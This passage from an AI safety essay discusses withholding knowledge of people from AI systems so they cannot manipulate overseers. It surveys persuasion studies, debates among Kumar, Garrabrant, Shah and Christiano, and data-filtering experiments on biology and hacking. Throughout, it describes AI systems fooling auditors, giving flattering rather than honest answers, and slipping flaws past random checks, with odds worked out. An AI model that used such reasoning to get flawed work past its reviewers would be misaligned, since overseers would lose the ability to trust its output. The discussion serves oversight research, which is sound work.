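*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that reading a short warning before talking with a persuasive model also gave people some protection. Knowing that the other side is an AI may not be enough. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents recognised it as an AI. Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved towards its position more than those who thought they had debated a person, although they may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were good.

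An overseer who knows a subject well may also be harder to persuade with a bad argument about it. In the earlier version of that study, participants were less likely to change their minds, in either direction, on topics that a separate group had rated as more familiar. But none of these trials tested trained reviewers on their own technical work.

### What every system already knew

All these experiments used models that had already learned a great deal about people. Even the smallest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, with half a billion weights, had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding personal information, such as the 13.9 bits in the debates, to this general knowledge. They don't show how persuasive a model would be without that knowledge.

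The finding that individual facts add little could support keeping an AI ignorant of people. If most of a model's ability to persuade comes from general knowledge about people, removing that knowledge might make it much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among models given the same conversational training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But larger models also write better and know more about the issues, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing about people.

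Knowledge of the subject might be enough for some kinds of persuasion. A model needs to know about politics to fill a political conversation with claims, and a domain-restricted AI could make many claims about mathematics. To separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of knowing about people, researchers would have to compare models that know the same mathematics but have read different amounts about people, and measure how often each gets a flawed proof past a reviewer.

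## Keeping an AI ignorant of people as a safeguard

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for keeping an AI ignorant of people mainly because an overseer's check gives better evidence about the AI's work if the AI knows little about the overseer. That ignorance might also make the AI less persuasive.

### Why an audit should be independent

In one example, an advanced AI designs a public transport network for a new city. The AI's designers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from made-up cities, some outlandish. The resulting plans look sensible and come with arguments and statistics in their favour. The designers must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

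Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. An AI that knows only about transport can make a plan look good mainly by making it good. An AI that also has a model of its auditors can search for plans they are likely to approve, and a plan that merely looks good may be easier to find than one that is good.

Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then

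(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If a model of the auditors helps the AI get 80% of its bad plans approved, the chance that an approved plan is good falls to 53%. The designers then learn almost nothing from the audit, since they already knew that half the plans were good.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the difference in terms of mutual information. They say an AI's output has higher mutual information with the auditors' judgement if the AI has a model of people. They compare this to an exam, where a good mark is strong evidence that a student knows the subject if they studied the subject itself, but weaker evidence if they studied past papers.

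This argument applies even to an AI with no bad goals, since training on people's approval can teach it to exploit their mistakes.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that an audit can't be completely independent, because an AI can't produce a plan that suits the people who will use it without some information about what people want. He also thought independent audits would reduce the risk far less than giving the AI the right goals. But information about passengers doesn't necessarily help an AI mislead auditors. It could know that passengers dislike long waits without knowing that its auditors never look at the maintenance budget.

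### What happens after a rejection

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models doesn't keep an audit fully independent. When auditors find a flaw, the designers debug the system and try again. The flaws that auditors miss remain, so repeated audits favour systems that fool the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than that of a human model inside the system, which can influence the system's work far more often than an audit can.

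Suppose the designers test up to ten versions and stop at the first one the auditors approve. The auditors could approve any of the ten or none, so the result carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5, bits of information about the auditors. By contrast, training on feedback can use tens of thousands of human comparisons. But each additional version tested is another chance for the auditors to miss a flaw.

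The auditors also tell the designers more than yes or no. If they explained each rejection in 500 characters, at one bit per character, the explanations would total 5,000 bits over ten rounds. Most of this information would concern the plans, but some would show what the auditors look for. If the designers used the explanations to train the next version, the AI could learn that too.

### Telling honest modelling from manipulation

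Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They worry that a small mistake by the developers could turn an AI that predicts people into one that uses its predictions against them. Their simple example is a bug that reverses the sign of an AI's goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then try to avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy people's preferences would try to frustrate them.

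By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed, as he explained in a discussion with Shah. He now cared most about whether overseers who look inside a system can tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking. He thought researchers might, with 20 years of work, learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them.

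An AI explaining a proof to a reviewer has to predict which steps the reviewer will find hard to follow, whether it wants to write clearly or hide a gap. An overseer who could see the AI making this prediction still wouldn't know why. But if the AI was supposed to know nothing about people, the prediction alone would be a warning.

This makes ignorance part of a monitoring scheme, which works only if overseers have reliable tools for reading an AI's thoughts. They would also have to decide which topics the AI must not think about. When an audience member asked about decision theory, Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was already dangerous, though less so than thinking about people. Shah agreed that a ban would probably have to cover it. That could mean leaving out game theory and parts of economics and computer security. Garrabrant wasn't sure that an AI could become very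 capable without thinking about agents at all.

### What developers would give up

Shah's main objection to the original proposal was that a useful AI needs a lot of information about what people want. An AI could behave in many ways, and people want only a few of them. If one transport plan in a million would suit the city, for example, the designers have to supply about 20 bits of information. A general preference for plans with few side effects provides only a few bits. Shah thought the most useful systems would obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and would inevitably understand people well. He contrasted Apple's assistant Siri with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

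How serious this is depends on the task. A theorem prover can get its goal from a formal statement. Planners could give a transport AI many of its 20 bits as limits on cost, travel time and crowding, without describing anyone's psychology. But Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit instructions tend to leave out things people care about, and that it is unclear how an AI that only proves theorems would lead to a better future. Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering instead of marketing. He thought an AI's task would affect how much it learned about people more than its training method would.

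A company that left human models out of its AI might also lose customers to rivals that included them. Shah expected the restriction to matter only if the whole world coordinated, or if one developer was so far ahead that it could build something less useful and still compete.

In the 2021 discussion, Shah and Garrabrant identified another drawback: developers would have to give up much of their oversight of how the AI reasons. A program can check whether a simulated bridge stands up without revealing much about people, but a person usually has to judge whether the reasoning behind the bridge was sensible, and each judgement reveals something about that person. For an AI that does physics, Shah guessed that feedback on its reasoning might multiply the information it receives about people by ten, though he stressed that he had made up the number. For an AI that does marketing, he guessed an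 increase of about 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people.

Without this feedback, the AI would have to discover how to reason by trial and error. It might arrive at methods that its overseers don't understand, which could hide a bad goal as effectively as manipulation. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger, but argued that the two risks were too different to compare directly. He thought researchers should work on both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

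Their disagreement depended largely on how well they expected oversight to work. Shah expected it to be good enough to stop an AI that knew about people from manipulating them. He thought this approach was over 100 times more likely to succeed than a plan without human models. Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about oversight, so he was more willing to investigate doing without human models, even though he considered that unlikely to work.

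### An AI that teaches itself about people

Even if developers managed to build an AI with no model of people, it might develop one later. One commenter in a later debate imagined an AI with separate modules for different skills, whose developers had switched off the module for manipulating people. To be useful, the AI would also need a general ability to learn, so that it could repair machines invented after it was built. With that ability, it could also learn to manipulate people, and it would have a reason to do so, since influencing people helps with almost any goal.

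Shah mostly accepted that an AI somewhat more capable than people would be safer if it knew nothing about them, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. He worried that a far more capable AI might want more resources, start to investigate the outside world, discover people and learn about them quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the restriction forever, but saw it as a way to get useful scientific work out of an AI until people had something better.

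Even a very capable AI needs data to learn. One that sees only equations and simulated materials has few ways to find out what its reviewer overlooks. If it also sees which of its reports the reviewer rejects, it can start to work this out from the rejections.

### Two ways for information to get in

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had worked on the backflip experiment, considered whether keeping an AI ignorant of people could help make it honest. Suppose developers train an AI by asking it questions and rewarding answers that people consider correct. They hope it will learn to report what it knows, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would say, which earns at least as much reward. If the AI knows that a bridge has a crack its evaluator can't see, the honest answer is that the bridge is unsafe, but the evaluator will reward it for saying the bridge is fine.

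An AI that knew nothing about people would find it harder to predict their answers, so it might learn to answer honestly instead. Christiano agreed that complete ignorance would leave an AI with no existing model of people to reuse. He doubted that developers could achieve it, because anything people make reveals something about how they think. The parts list for an engine, for example, shows which pieces its designers thought of as separate. The AI could use such clues to predict people's answers, while an AI that only reported what it knew might have no use for them. Training could then produce something between honesty and prediction. Christiano thought a moderate leak of information about people might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

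The other problem is that training an AI to answer questions gives it information about people, whatever else it has read. The AI may represent a bridge as millions of numbers, while people talk about cracks and supports. To answer questions, it has to translate between the two. Every approved answer is an example of how people see the world, and Christiano argued that these examples would be enough for the AI to work out the human view. The robot hand that learned to fake a grasp also learned from feedback alone. Developers can't fix this by removing documents, because the information comes from the answers they use to train the AI.

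They would also struggle to check whether an AI was still ignorant. To measure mutual information directly, they would have to train the AI many times in worlds where people were different and see whether its internal states changed, but they have only one world. A commenter on Christiano's post considered using a second AI to extract facts about people from the first. If the second AI already knows those facts, its correct answers don't show that the first AI knows them too. If it knows little and has little time to learn, it might not be able to read the facts in the form the first AI stores them.

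### Hidden facts and secret keys

Christiano objected more generally that keeping an AI ignorant is "security through obscurity", a computer security term for a defence that works only as long as attackers don't find out how it works. Developers who rely on ignorance have to hide a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out.

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the whole method of encryption, and they keep only a key secret. The key is a random number, so nobody can work it out by studying its owner, and the owner can replace it if it leaks. Facts about human weaknesses make worse secrets, because an AI can infer them from other facts about people, and overseers can't replace a blind spot once an AI discovers it.

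Suppose an overseer has one of 1,024 equally likely weaknesses, and an AI learns one useful bit about it each month. After ten months, the AI knows which weakness it is. If the AI is instead trying to learn a random number from 1 to 1,024 that changes every month, it never has more than one bit about the current number, so its chance of guessing it stays at 1 in 512.

Christiano sometimes hoped that developers could involve other AI systems in training, making the process too complex for an AI to reason about. He compared this to hiding a key, or to giving the defender more computing power than the attacker, rather than to hiding the details of the method.

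Random checks, like the surprise readings in Gujarat, are a simpler kind of key. Suppose a report has 50 sections, and after the AI submits it, a computer picks five at random for the reviewer to check. There are 2,118,760 possible selections, so specifying one takes about 21 bits, and the AI could get none of them from even a perfect understanding of the reviewer.

This protection is weaker than the 21 bits suggest, because the AI doesn't have to guess the whole selection, as it would with a password. If it puts one flaw in one section, it has a 90% chance of avoiding the check. Random checks work much better against a plan that needs many flaws. If the AI has to put flaws in ten different sections, the chance that the reviewer checks none of them is 31%. If it has to get one flaw through in each of 20 reports, and the company shuts it down at the first discovery, its chance of success is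 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That figure assumes the reviewer recognises any flaw in the sections they check.

Christiano preferred to look for methods that would work even if an AI understood people and its own training well. He didn't entirely dismiss keeping an AI ignorant, since hiding information got around the specific reasons he had given for thinking honest answers are hard to train. He said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

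### Withholding biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) has since tested how well an AI can be kept ignorant of another subject, biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers were concerned about models whose weights are public, because anyone can train them further. Extra training of several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards.

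O'Brien and colleagues made a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In the final stage, a milder filter used a small language model to decide which flagged documents were safe to keep. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

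The standard multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

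The ignorance was also hard to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times as well as earlier safeguards did.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. At one bit per character, a 1,500-character abstract contains only about 1,500 bits of information. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped to prevent the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood extra training and a supplied abstract together.

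The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to protect them further. This helped little and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. Developers who tried to mislead an AI about its overseers might have the same problem, since even false descriptions of people would teach it that people have beliefs and make mistakes.

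### Withholding hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar attempt to limit the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before making the weights public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model had become better at hacking as its training expanded. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

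The company then tested how often the model could exploit recently discovered flaws in real software within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Without the cuts, the hacking score would have risen by 57.2 points, and they prevented only about a sixth of that rise. Most of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at programming and at long tasks in general.

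The cuts also came late in training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training added at the end, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues removed the biology material before training began, which may be one reason their filter worked better. The tests also differed, since the biology questions asked for facts, while the hacking tasks gave the model the software's source code and a hint and left it to work out the rest.

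### Would it work for psychology?

These results show that developers can keep a model ignorant of a specialised subject without making it noticeably worse at others. Human psychology would be much harder to remove because, while most documents never mention pathogens, nearly everything people write reflects how they think. Even a proof does, through the order of its steps and the obvious ones it skips. A filter that removed every such trace would leave almost nothing to train an AI on.

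O'Brien and colleagues also found limits to filtering. Two other research teams had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests.

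Manipulation may involve both precise facts and general tendencies. Developers could keep a precise fact out of the training data, such as the fact that a particular reviewer never checks the units in an equation. Presenting weak work confidently is more like a general tendency, and an AI could pick it up from almost any feedback that rewards it.

Hacking may be a closer comparison than biology, because a good programmer can find flaws in a program without having studied hacking. Similarly, an AI that is very good at checking proofs might guess which errors its reviewer would miss. Filtering out psychology wouldn't remove that ability, and removing the ability would make the AI worse at mathematics.

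The filtered models easily used a single abstract, which is also worrying because an AI could come across a short description of its reviewers in a company document. But those models lacked only a small part of what they would otherwise have known. They still understood English and general science, so they could make sense of the abstract. An AI that had never learned about people might get much less out of a page about its reviewers.

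To build such an AI, developers would probably have to choose what to include in its training data instead of what to remove. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in a virtual world generated by a program, which would contain far less information about people than text or video does. Researchers could then repeat the test with the abstracts, giving the AI a page about its reviewers' habits and measuring whether it got flawed work past them more often.
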